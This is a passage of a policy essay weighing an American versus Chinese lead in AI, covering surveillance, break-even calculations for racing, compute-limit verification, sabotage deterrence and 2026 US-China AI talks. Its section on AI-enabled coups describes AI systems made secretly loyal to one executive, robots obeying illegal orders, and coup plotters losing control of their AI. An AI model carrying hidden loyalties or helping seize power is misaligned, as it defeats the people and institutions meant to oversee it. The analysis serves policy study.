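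The distinction is useful, but China also represses people abroad. In 2023 Hong Kong's police offered rewards of HK$1 million (about $128,000) for help catching activists living in Western countries, and the Chinese state wants language models that can monitor Tibetan and Uyghur speakers abroad. China has also built military bases on disputed reefs and threatens to take Taiwan by force. Its conduct at home gives its neighbours reason to worry, but its actions towards them are better evidence of the threat it poses.

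### What could China do with a lead?

The size of the lead matters a great deal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country facing a rival with AI three years more advanced could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. To gain such a lead, China would have to close the current gap of six to nine months between its public models and those of the United States, then pull three years ahead with far less compute. That would be possible if AI progress kept speeding up, but it is far from the present situation.

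With a smaller lead, China could still spread its methods by selling them. It exports surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots and genetic products, or in American exports of surveillance AI. They suggest that the Chinese government's demand for control at home helped make Chinese companies so competitive in this trade. This is the best evidence that repression in one country can affect people in others.

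The buyers, however, chose these surveillance systems, and China became the largest seller without leading in general AI models. A police force can find protesters with a product several years behind the frontier, so keeping American models ahead would do little to stop these sales. Cheaper alternatives with better safeguards might do more, as might surveillance export rules that other producers also accepted.

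### Could control become permanent?

Lock-in occurs when a political order becomes nearly impossible to change. Dictatorships have usually been vulnerable because the ruler dies, loses a war or runs out of money, or because enough soldiers and officials stop obeying. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters and went to prison for it, but other units carried out the order.

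AI could remove this limit. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the British research group Forethought, describes how a ruler could replace soldiers, civil servants and workers with AI systems loyal only to the ruler. Strikes would then achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even close allies. The AI systems might keep pursuing the ruler's aims far into the future, which would remove the problem of succession.

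Lock-in would require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, planning and persuasion, along with robots that could do soldiers' jobs. Nothing China uses on its people today comes close, and the police in Xinjiang needed huge numbers of officials to act on what their computers flagged. Present surveillance is therefore evidence of what the Communist Party might want from much more powerful AI, but it doesn't show that lock-in has begun.

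People who favour an American lead disagree about how bad a permanent Chinese order would be. Some think daily life might be freer than it is now, because a government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from a protest or a rude remark. It could perhaps use small drones to stop an armed revolt instead of policing everyone's opinions in advance. The evidence for this is poor, since secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. Even if this one did, the freedom to criticise it would be worth much less if criticism couldn't change anything.

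On this view, the larger loss would be future moral progress. Over the past few centuries, open societies have come to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and a party with permanent power could prevent further changes of this kind. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and is a liberal democracy, so the obstacle seems to be the party more than the culture. But the risk of blocking moral progress is a reason to fear permanent power in anyone's hands. For example, if the American government could have made its values permanent in 1850, it would have kept slavery.

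### Would an American lead help people in China?

Amodei accepts that Chinese people are the most likely victims of Chinese repression. An American lead would not by itself help them, because a government does not need the best models to watch its own population. If a later generation of AI made it possible to govern without loyal soldiers, China could have that technology within about a year of the United States, unless the American lead had grown much longer by then. Amodei worries that the world could divide into blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, that could not conquer one another but could each repress their own people.

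The leading country would have to use its advantage to change how China is governed. *Peace vs. Human Rights* (2023), published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, finds little evidence that threats, heavy sanctions or a refusal to talk improve ordinary people's lives in the long run. That may be too pessimistic, since foreign sanctions probably helped to end apartheid in South Africa, but South Africa was much smaller than China and had far less power to retaliate. Trying to overthrow the government of a nuclear power could also cause the war that the lead was meant to prevent.

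The gentlest proposal is for democracies to make cooperation attractive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share its benefits and keep full authority over their own affairs, but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Governments that had not yet built a surveillance state might well accept these terms, but China's leaders probably would not if they thought they would lose power by giving up these tools.

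In the break-even test, if Uyghurs live under the same surveillance whichever country leads, their suffering lowers both R and U, the value of an American lead. Only the harm that a Chinese lead would add should count in favour of an American one. That might include control over people elsewhere, or control in China that lasted longer because nobody outside could challenge it. Someone who cites Xinjiang as a reason to race has to explain how winning would help people there, or how losing would cause similar treatment somewhere else.

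### When the leading democracy also watches its people

American officials photograph people in the street for face recognition, combine databases that used to be separate, and have investigated foreign students over their political views. Critics say this weakens the claim that an American lead would be better for freedom. The Quincy Institute says it is hard to take American complaints about human rights in Cuba seriously while the United States runs a camp there that holds people indefinitely.

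The case for an American lead requires only that the United States would use its power better than China would, so hypocrisy does not refute it. The detention of up to a million people in Xinjiang is far worse than anything American officials have done with AI. But the case depends on the size of the difference between the two countries, and every new abuse in the United States makes it smaller. Because the leader would hold its power in the future, how each country is changing matters as well as how it behaves now.

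Defenders of an American lead reply that democracies can correct their abuses. Weissbrodt and Finnegan (2020), reviewing research on what causes human rights violations, find that democratic governments tend to protect a broad range of rights better, especially where judges are independent. The United States has corrected serious abuses before. From 1956 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups, and tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. In 1971 burglars stole files about the programme from an FBI office and sent them to newspapers. The Senate later investigated, and in 1978 Congress required a court's approval for most intelligence wiretaps inside the country. Correction took more than 20 years, but nobody in China could have forced a similar inquiry into the camps in Xinjiang.

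But courts and elections mainly protect a country's own people. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and American law lets the NSA collect their messages without a warrant. So for most of humanity, misuse of an American lead could be corrected only if American voters, judges or journalists objected to what their government did abroad. They sometimes object, as they did to the Vietnam War, but usually later than they do to abuses against Americans.

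### Coups that need no soldiers

Even in a democracy, correcting abuses of power depends on people willing to disobey. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The soldiers who got inside did not drag the lawmakers out, and those present voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Robots that followed the president's orders might have cleared the building before the vote.

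Forethought argues that AI could make coups possible even in long-established democracies, where they are now very rare. The simplest way would be for a leader to insist on AI that obeyed the leader above everyone else. In one of its scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when they conflict. The robots then obey some illegal orders. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces did not intervene.

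The danger could also come from inside an AI company. If AI had replaced most of the company's engineers, an executive could order the AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to that executive, and those successors might later run the army's drones. Or a few people could keep the strongest hacking and planning systems for themselves. According to Forethought, a small group would find it much harder to take over a country if many people had access to similar AI.

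Racing makes several of these dangers worse. Armies that fear falling behind are more likely to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has settled whom the weapons should obey. An American commission has recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, which would put the most powerful AI under the control of a few people. Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they must to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that developers disclose what their models can do. A government in a race would be tempted to reject these safeguards as too slow or too revealing.

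A coup could also lead to loss of control over AI. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, points out that people who use AI systems to seize power have to trust those systems to carry out the coup, and would then have few humans to help keep them in check.

Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than today's, and it does not estimate how likely a coup is. The same limits apply to the scenario of a permanent Chinese dictatorship run by AI, so advocates of racing can't treat only one of these as realistic. AI that could free the Communist Party from its dependence on soldiers could do the same for an American president. If the United States had gained a decisive advantage over other countries, whoever seized power in Washington would inherit it.

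### Amodei's limits

According to The Decoder, the central demand of Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He thinks mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda are always illegitimate. He is less absolute about fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. But he fears that a few people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

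The rule is hard to apply because democracies already resemble autocracies in having armies, spies and police, so a government has to decide which resemblances matter. The Decoder notes that Anthropic works with Palantir, which helps ICE track migrants. Some people will see this as surveillance the rule forbids, and others as ordinary law enforcement. In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon both opposed mass surveillance of Americans but could not agree on how to treat purchased data. The rule also mainly protects a country's own people, since Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within.

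His proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* are more precise. He would stop the government from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis and ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including by the police. Weapons used abroad would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and a panel of lawyers or the courts might be able to switch them off. Anyone facing prosecution or other government action would have the right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A judge can tell whether an agency has bought someone's location data much more easily than whether the country has become too much like China.

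Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes Amodei's own warning that the tools needed to fight autocracies could be "turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries". Whether a country can keep to his limits during a race probably depends on the tool. Officials could use the race as an excuse for mass surveillance, but it contributes little to winning, because reading Americans' messages does not produce better chips or missile defences.

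Espionage is a partial exception. A government that fears China will steal its models has a real reason to investigate some researchers, but it may go too far. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, led to charges against scientists for failing to disclose ties to China, and several of these cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it treated people of Chinese origin as suspects. More than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, so driving them away would also damage the American lead.

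Autonomous weapons are harder to forgo. If Chinese drones could choose targets in a fraction of a second, an American force that waited for a human to approve every shot might lose. Generals would therefore have a serious military argument for removing the human, but doing so would give a would-be dictator the most important tool for a coup. A law against using these weapons at home would help, but the weapons would still exist, and somebody would have to enforce the law against the person commanding them.

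Rivalry can also improve a government's behaviour. During the Cold War it gave the FBI a justification for spying on dissidents, but in 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. The Court ruled against segregated schools two years later. Rivalry is more likely to have this effect when a country is trying to win over people in other countries. A government trying to dominate them has less reason to care what they think of its conduct at home.

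### Comparing national programmes

Six criteria give a more exact comparison of how countries use AI than the labels "autocracy" and "democracy" do. Purpose is what officials want a system to achieve, such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping people from organising. Scale is how many people the system covers and how much it reveals about them. Legal limits are what the law forbids officials to do with it, and remedy is whether someone they have wronged can get the mistake corrected. Reversibility is whether the public can end a programme or remove the people in charge. Export is whether the country helps other governments use AI in the same way.

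| Criterion | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Crime and public services, but also preventing dissent | Mostly crime and immigration, with some monitoring of protesters | Mostly crime and fraud, though Hungary targeted Pride marches |
| Scale | Very large, and most intrusive in Xinjiang | Large and growing | Varies, but usually smaller |
| Legal limits | Weak for police and the party | Strong for some searches, weak for bought data | Strong for police, weak for national security |
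| Remedy | Very little against the police | Courts, if people can prove a programme affects them | Courts and privacy regulators, often slowly |
| Reversibility | Only if the party chooses | Elections, Congress and courts | Elections and courts, though weaker in some countries |
| Export | Largest seller, with a tilt towards less democratic buyers | Second-largest seller, with no such tilt | Germany is second in smart-city systems |

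China does worst on all six. The difference is greatest on remedy and reversibility, and smaller on scale, where the United States is moving in China's direction. Reversibility should probably matter most when comparing two possible futures, because an abuse that nobody can end could harm every later generation. One that the next government ends may harm people for four years or, like COINTELPRO, for fifteen.

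The European Union has the strongest legal limits, including broad bans that neither of the other two has. Its member countries still leave spy agencies largely outside the AI Act, and European companies sell surveillance equipment abroad, although EU rules from 2021 let governments block some sales that could help repression. Europe shows that a rich democracy can write strict limits into law, but it is well behind in the race for the best models, so its example is not evidence that such limits would survive that race.

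The table describes how the three governments behave now. If Congress and the courts could no longer control the American government, it would score much worse on the last four criteria than on scale, so its lead would be less valuable to the rest of the world.

### The break-even test again

The table below starts with the original example and then changes only the value of each lead. The illustrative chance of catastrophe stays at 5 per cent with restraint and 15 per cent with racing, and the illustrative chance of leading stays at 50 per cent with restraint and 80 per cent with racing.

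| Value of an American lead (U) | Value of a Chinese lead (R) | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7125 | 0.765 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6175 | 0.629 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7125 | 0.663 |

If American surveillance lowers U to 0.8, racing is only slightly better than restraint. If a Chinese lead would also be less bad than feared, perhaps because China would mostly leave other countries alone, R might be 0.7, which would make restraint clearly better.

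The case for racing depends on how large the gap between the two futures is relative to what a catastrophe would destroy. With these probabilities, racing is better only if R is less than about 67 per cent of U. When U is 1 and R is 0.7, restraint has the higher expected value, 0.8075 against 0.799. When U is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the gap is still 0.3, but racing is better because both futures are worse and a catastrophe would destroy less. People who are pessimistic about both governments may be more willing to risk a catastrophe, which is a good reason to check whether the pessimism is justified.

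The three steps of the argument about repression give a rough way to estimate R. China would have to want lasting control over others, be able to impose it, and be able to make it permanent. Suppose each step has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, and a Chinese lead would be worth 0.1 with lasting control and 0.9 without it. Lasting control would then have a 12.5 per cent chance and R would be 0.8, so racing would be a mistake even with U at 1. Each step would have to be about two thirds likely to bring R below 0.67, and nearly 80 per cent likely to bring it down to 0.5, so someone can think each step more likely than not and still have no reason to race.

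So far U, the value of an American lead, has been the same whether or not the United States races. But a race might lower it by leading to rushed autonomous weapons, a secretive national project or closer monitoring of researchers. In the original example, with R at 0.5, racing is no longer the better choice if it lowers U from 1 to less than about 0.92. Racing would do this if it made an American dictatorship about 15 percentage points more likely, assuming such a dictatorship would be as bad for the world as a Chinese lead. If U started at 0.8, a fall to 0.78 would be enough to remove racing's advantage.

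## Could states cooperate or deter each other instead?

A government that races for the sake of safety has to show that nothing less dangerous would protect it about as well. It has four main alternatives. Rivals could share safety research, limit the training of frontier models, build the most powerful AI together, or threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far.

### Shared safety research

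Safety research is the easiest thing for states to share because it requires little trust. Neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of an AI system, since the damage would probably cross borders. If researchers in one country find a better way to test whether a model is deceiving its users, they can publish it, and developers elsewhere can try it on their own models without having to check that the other side kept a promise.

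Rendall and colleagues point out that one state could do much of this alone. Although a single careless developer could release a dangerous system, a safety method only has to be invented once, and other developers then have good reason to adopt it. They suggest bringing more Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states could cooperate on preventing misuse, helping societies adapt to AI, and developing tools to check compliance with later agreements. These projects are largely independent, so one could continue if another collapsed.

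Some safety research also makes AI more useful, so a government that wanted to protect its lead might keep it secret. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to stop them from giving harmful ones, and the same method helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell. Sharing research also does less to prevent accidents caused by haste than those caused by ignorance, because publishing a safety test doesn't make a hurried company run it.

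### Limits on frontier training

States could address haste by agreeing not to train models with more than a certain amount of compute, or to exceed that limit only after agreed safety tests. They would first have to declare their large data centres, which are hard to hide. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also count the chips as they leave and check later that they are where they should be.

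It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors would collect the snapshots from a random sample of chips, ask the developer how the model was trained, and repeat small parts of that training to check the account. This would work only if the owner could not tamper with the chips.

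Inspections can also reveal secrets, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a central obstacle. Researchers are looking for ways for inspectors to confirm that a developer has obeyed a rule while learning as little else as possible. For example, an inspector might learn how much compute went into a model but nothing about its design.

A simple calculation shows how good the inspections would have to be. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats without getting caught and loses L if it is caught. It does better to comply if the chance of detection is above

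G / (G + L)

If G is three times L, the chance of detection has to be above 75 per cent. Inspectors who visited a random 20 per cent of large data centres each month would have about a 74 per cent chance of catching a six-month training run at one of them, which is just too low. Visiting 30 per cent a month would raise the chance to 88 per cent. Both estimates assume that the inspectors know about every large data centre and can recognise a forbidden run.

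If a state thought that cheating would let it dominate the world, its gain from cheating undetected might be 20 times its loss from being caught, and the chance of detection would have to be above 95 per cent to deter it. Harsher punishment would lower that threshold. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit there are few concrete ideas for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions, which are difficult to impose on either of the world's two largest economies.

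Limits on compute also get weaker as developers find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually try to monitor ordinary offices. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think it may be more practical to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders, such as repairing software, though nobody yet knows how far this could shift the balance. A limit on training could therefore give people some years to prepare, but it would not be a permanent solution.

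### A treaty that held and one that failed

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bases, and sent inspectors to watch the other's missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, until inspections ended in 2001, inspectors were also stationed outside one missile factory in each country to check what came out. The treaty held for about two decades. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

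The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke from the start, had no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Even with inspections, the treaty would have been hard to enforce, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons.

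Chips and data centres are large, expensive and countable, like missiles, but a data centre can use the same equipment for harmless and forbidden purposes, like a laboratory. An agreement limiting how much compute each side has could probably be about as reliable as the INF Treaty. An agreement limiting what each side does with its compute would be closer in reliability to the Biological Weapons Convention until something like Shavit's method works.

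### An international project

States could also run the most advanced AI research as a single joint project and ban it everywhere else. This would simplify inspection, because any very large training run outside the project would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The model for this kind of cooperation is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for the control of atomic energy. An international authority would have owned or managed the world's uranium and its dangerous nuclear plants, and states that broke the rules could not have vetoed their punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, largely because it would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working.

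A joint AI project would face the same difficulty. If American companies handed over their methods first, the United States would lose its lead before it knew whether China would stop its own projects, while if China stopped first, it would have to rely on American goodwill. The project would also concentrate enormous power in whoever ran it, with no rival to keep them in check, and its staff could take what they learned home to a secret national programme.

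A joint laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid most of these problems. Soviet and Western physicists worked together at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, during the Cold War. But sharing research in this way would not stop anyone from racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that trusts its rival too little to cooperate could rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, a term for nuclear deterrence.

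Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project. They would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. If every major power believed this, none would start. They wouldn't need a treaty or inspectors, but each would need spies good enough to find out how far its rivals had got.

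Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves more study but see several ways it could fail. The milder attacks might not work, because cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime, and a large AI project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 machines at an Iranian uranium plant in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war.

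A state could also attack by mistake if it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence in a particular building, perhaps because the rival had become more secretive. If each of two states had a 1 per cent chance of making this mistake each year, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be about 18 per cent. The threat would also fail to deter leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction, because they would not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it.

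MAIM also wouldn't stop progress for good, because attacks on data centres don't prevent researchers from finding more efficient methods. It might even make AI more dangerous, since each state would want systems that could outwit and overpower its rivals. But a race has its own risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which risk is greater.

The United States and China could make deterrence less dangerous by telling each other what they would regard as a threat to their survival and sharing enough information to rule out false alarms. But both steps are forms of cooperation, so Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less of an alternative to an agreement than it first appears. It would be more useful as temporary support for one, because the threat of sabotage could slow both sides down while they worked out how to check on each other.

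### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a presidential meeting in California in 2023 led to talks in Switzerland the next year. The Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

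The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both countries. In May Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. The American government calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In September the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to report.

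A lot depends on those details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought a likely example would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan suggested an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Without a warning, the victim might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

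Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

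That agreement would matter a great deal if both armed forces kept to it, but VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It is also vague. An officer who has three seconds to approve a computer's choice of target takes part in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine. Neither side has offered a way to check what the other's weapons do.

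China has also made global proposals. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI to stay under human control, an equal right for all countries to develop it, and an end to exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In September 2026 its foreign ministry repeated its support for a central United Nations role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Ending exclusive groups would weaken American chip controls, which is one reason for Beijing to propose it. The 2023 initiative didn't limit the training of frontier models or propose inspections, so a country could follow it completely and still race.

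### Calls to slow down together

Scientists and some AI companies have asked for more than governments have been willing to discuss. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter signed by computer scientists, asked the United States to first help develop the tools for a joint slowdown, not to stop by itself. This order makes sense because a promise to slow down means little until someone can check it.

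In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and countries would then cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

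The American government was much less receptive. Trump said a smart president was the only safeguard AI needed. In Shenzhen two months later, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he also said "we have to be careful". Some members of Congress disagree. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

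Evaluators inside companies could also help with international agreements. If Chinese companies accepted them too, the two governments could compare the evaluators' findings without seeing each other's models. But evaluators chosen by a company or its own government would not reassure a rival. The INF Treaty worked partly because each side inspected the other.

### Does a lead help or ruin the bargain?

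Many Americans who want an agreement think the United States should widen its lead first. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that cooperation is harder to discuss because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this view, China would have more reason to accept limits if it expected to lose. Bessent sees no conflict between seeking an agreement and keeping the lead. In one interview, he said that the ban on autonomous military action had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

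The INF Treaty partly supports this view. The Soviet Union had hundreds of medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, and it refused to give them up until NATO began to deploy its own in 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out at first, but they returned in 1985, and two years later both sides agreed to destroy the missiles. The build-up gave the United States something to trade, but the agreement also depended on its willingness to give those missiles up. A country that wants a permanent advantage in AI can't offer to give up that advantage.

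The opposing view is that trying to get ahead convinces the rival that any proposal for limits is a trick. This suspicion hurt the talks in Switzerland. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companels' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, which had been legal until then. China's government objected, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new rules could strain relations. The presidents still met, so competition does not rule out all cooperation, but what they agreed to would require little sacrifice from either.

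Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would ever have a wide enough lead to impose safety rules on China. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either frighten the Chinese government into accepting the rules or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable losses.

A country can use a modest lead to bargain if it says in advance what it would give in return. The United States, for example, could offer to sell China more chips for data centres that accepted inspection. China would get compute it cannot yet make itself, and the United States would learn how some of it was being used. The offer becomes less valuable as Chinese chips improve, which is a reason to make it soon.

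### Helping a repressive government

Even a workable agreement might be wrong if it helped a government oppress its people. China's police already use DeepSeek's models, and a safety method that an American laboratory shared with DeepSeek could end up in the police's systems. The people who shared it would then be complicit, having knowingly contributed to someone else's wrong.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin say that how complicit a helper is depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for their contribution, how much difference it makes, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose. The camps in Xinjiang were a grave wrong, so even a fairly small contribution to something like them would be serious. But American safety researchers would not share the police's purpose, and what they shared might make no difference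 to surveillance.

Whether cooperation also helps governments with monitoring depends on what states share. Better models or chips increase capability, meaning what a government's AI systems can do, and can help with almost any form of monitoring. Most safety methods, which are meant to prevent accidents and misuse, do not, though some fall between safety and capability.

| What one country might share | How it could make AI safer | How it could help repression |
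|---|---|---|
| Warnings about accidents | Others can look for the same fault | Hardly at all |
| Tests of whether a model can help make weapons | Developers can hold back dangerous models | Hardly at all |
| Ways to make models follow instructions | Systems are less likely to act against human intentions | Censorship systems become more obedient |
| Ways to filter training data | Models learn less about making weapons | Models learn less about banned politics |
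| Chips or the models themselves | Little, unless they come with inspections | They can improve almost any kind of monitoring |

Warnings and weapons tests are therefore easy to justify. The methods in the third and fourth rows need more care, though Chinese developers have censored their models for years and would probably learn little about censorship from American ones. A shared method could also protect people the Chinese government mistreats. A pandemic designed with AI would kill Uyghurs as well as police officers, and refusing to help prevent it would not free anyone.

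An agreement on AI should not become an excuse for selling equipment directly to the police, as Thermo Fisher did when it supplied DNA sequencers to police in Xinjiang. Those sales contributed to a programme of control and brought nothing in return that made the world safer.

The objection applies to both sides. Chinese scientists could reasonably ask whether a method they shared would help American officials track down migrants or foreign students with unpopular opinions.

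### Monitoring and the people it reaches

Verification is a form of surveillance, and Rendall and colleagues ask whether states would accept as much of it as a moratorium would require. The smaller the computers inspectors need to monitor, the more verification intrudes on ordinary people. If inspectors need to monitor only a few hundred large data centres, the owners are companies and governments, which have no right to privacy comparable to a person's. Counting the chips in those data centres does not reveal anyone's private messages.

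The danger grows as the compute needed for a powerful model falls. To enforce the same limit, governments would have to watch smaller firms and universities, then require anyone who rents computing power to identify themselves, and perhaps eventually inspect home computers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a society that protects itself from home-made weapons of mass destruction by making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones. He did not recommend this, but he argued that if a technology were dangerous enough and easy enough to make, a society might have few other ways to survive.

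An agreement could reduce this danger by covering only data centres above a fixed size and by expiring unless governments renewed it. The law could also forbid officials to use the information for anything else. This rule would protect people better where courts can enforce it against the police. In China the main protection would have to be technical, so that inspectors collected only information about chips and training runs and had no personal data to misuse.

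### Agreements that protect rulers

Governments might also cooperate against their own people. In 2001 China, Russia and four Central Asian countries signed the Shanghai Convention, promising to help each other fight terrorism, separatism and extremism. Human rights groups say it has helped governments send dissidents and Uyghurs back to countries where they face torture or prison. All the signatories faced some real terrorism, but the convention's terms were broad enough to include peaceful opponents.

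An AI agreement could go the same way. Bessent said in May that one aim of the talks was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He meant groups such as terrorists and criminals, and an AI that helped them build biological weapons would endanger everyone. But newspapers, opposition parties and human rights groups are non-state actors too. If only governments and a few approved companies had the best AI, citizens would find it harder to expose or resist a government that used AI against them.

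China's 2023 initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Many democracies would like to stop foreign propaganda, but Beijing could use the same wording to object to an American chatbot that gave an accurate answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre, or to a tool that helped people get around censorship. Rulers in both countries might find it convenient to ban such things, and the people the ban would harm are not represented in the talks.

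The safest terms cover physical harm, not opinions. A government could easily use a ban on AI that "threatens social stability" against a dissident, but it would find that difficult with a rule that requires it to report an AI system that has shut down a hospital. Governments should also publish whatever they agree to, because citizens can't object to terms they have never seen. The agreement in Shenzhen appears harmless, but it is unwritten.

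### Arms control between governments that condemned each other

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear arms control for decades without either approving of how the other treated its people. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty four years later. On 30 May 1988, during a visit to Moscow, he met nearly a hundred dissidents and people whom the Soviet government had refused to let emigrate. Two days later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, exchanged the documents that brought the treaty into force.

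Reagan's visit is good evidence that a government can negotiate about weapons and condemn repression in the same week, but weaker evidence that negotiations reduce repression. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union promised to respect human rights. A group of Soviet citizens began to report on whether it did, and the authorities sent many of them to prison or into exile. Their reports still gave foreign governments facts to raise in later talks. Conditions improved in the late 1980s mainly because Gorbachev had decided to change the country, although foreign pressure may have encouraged him.

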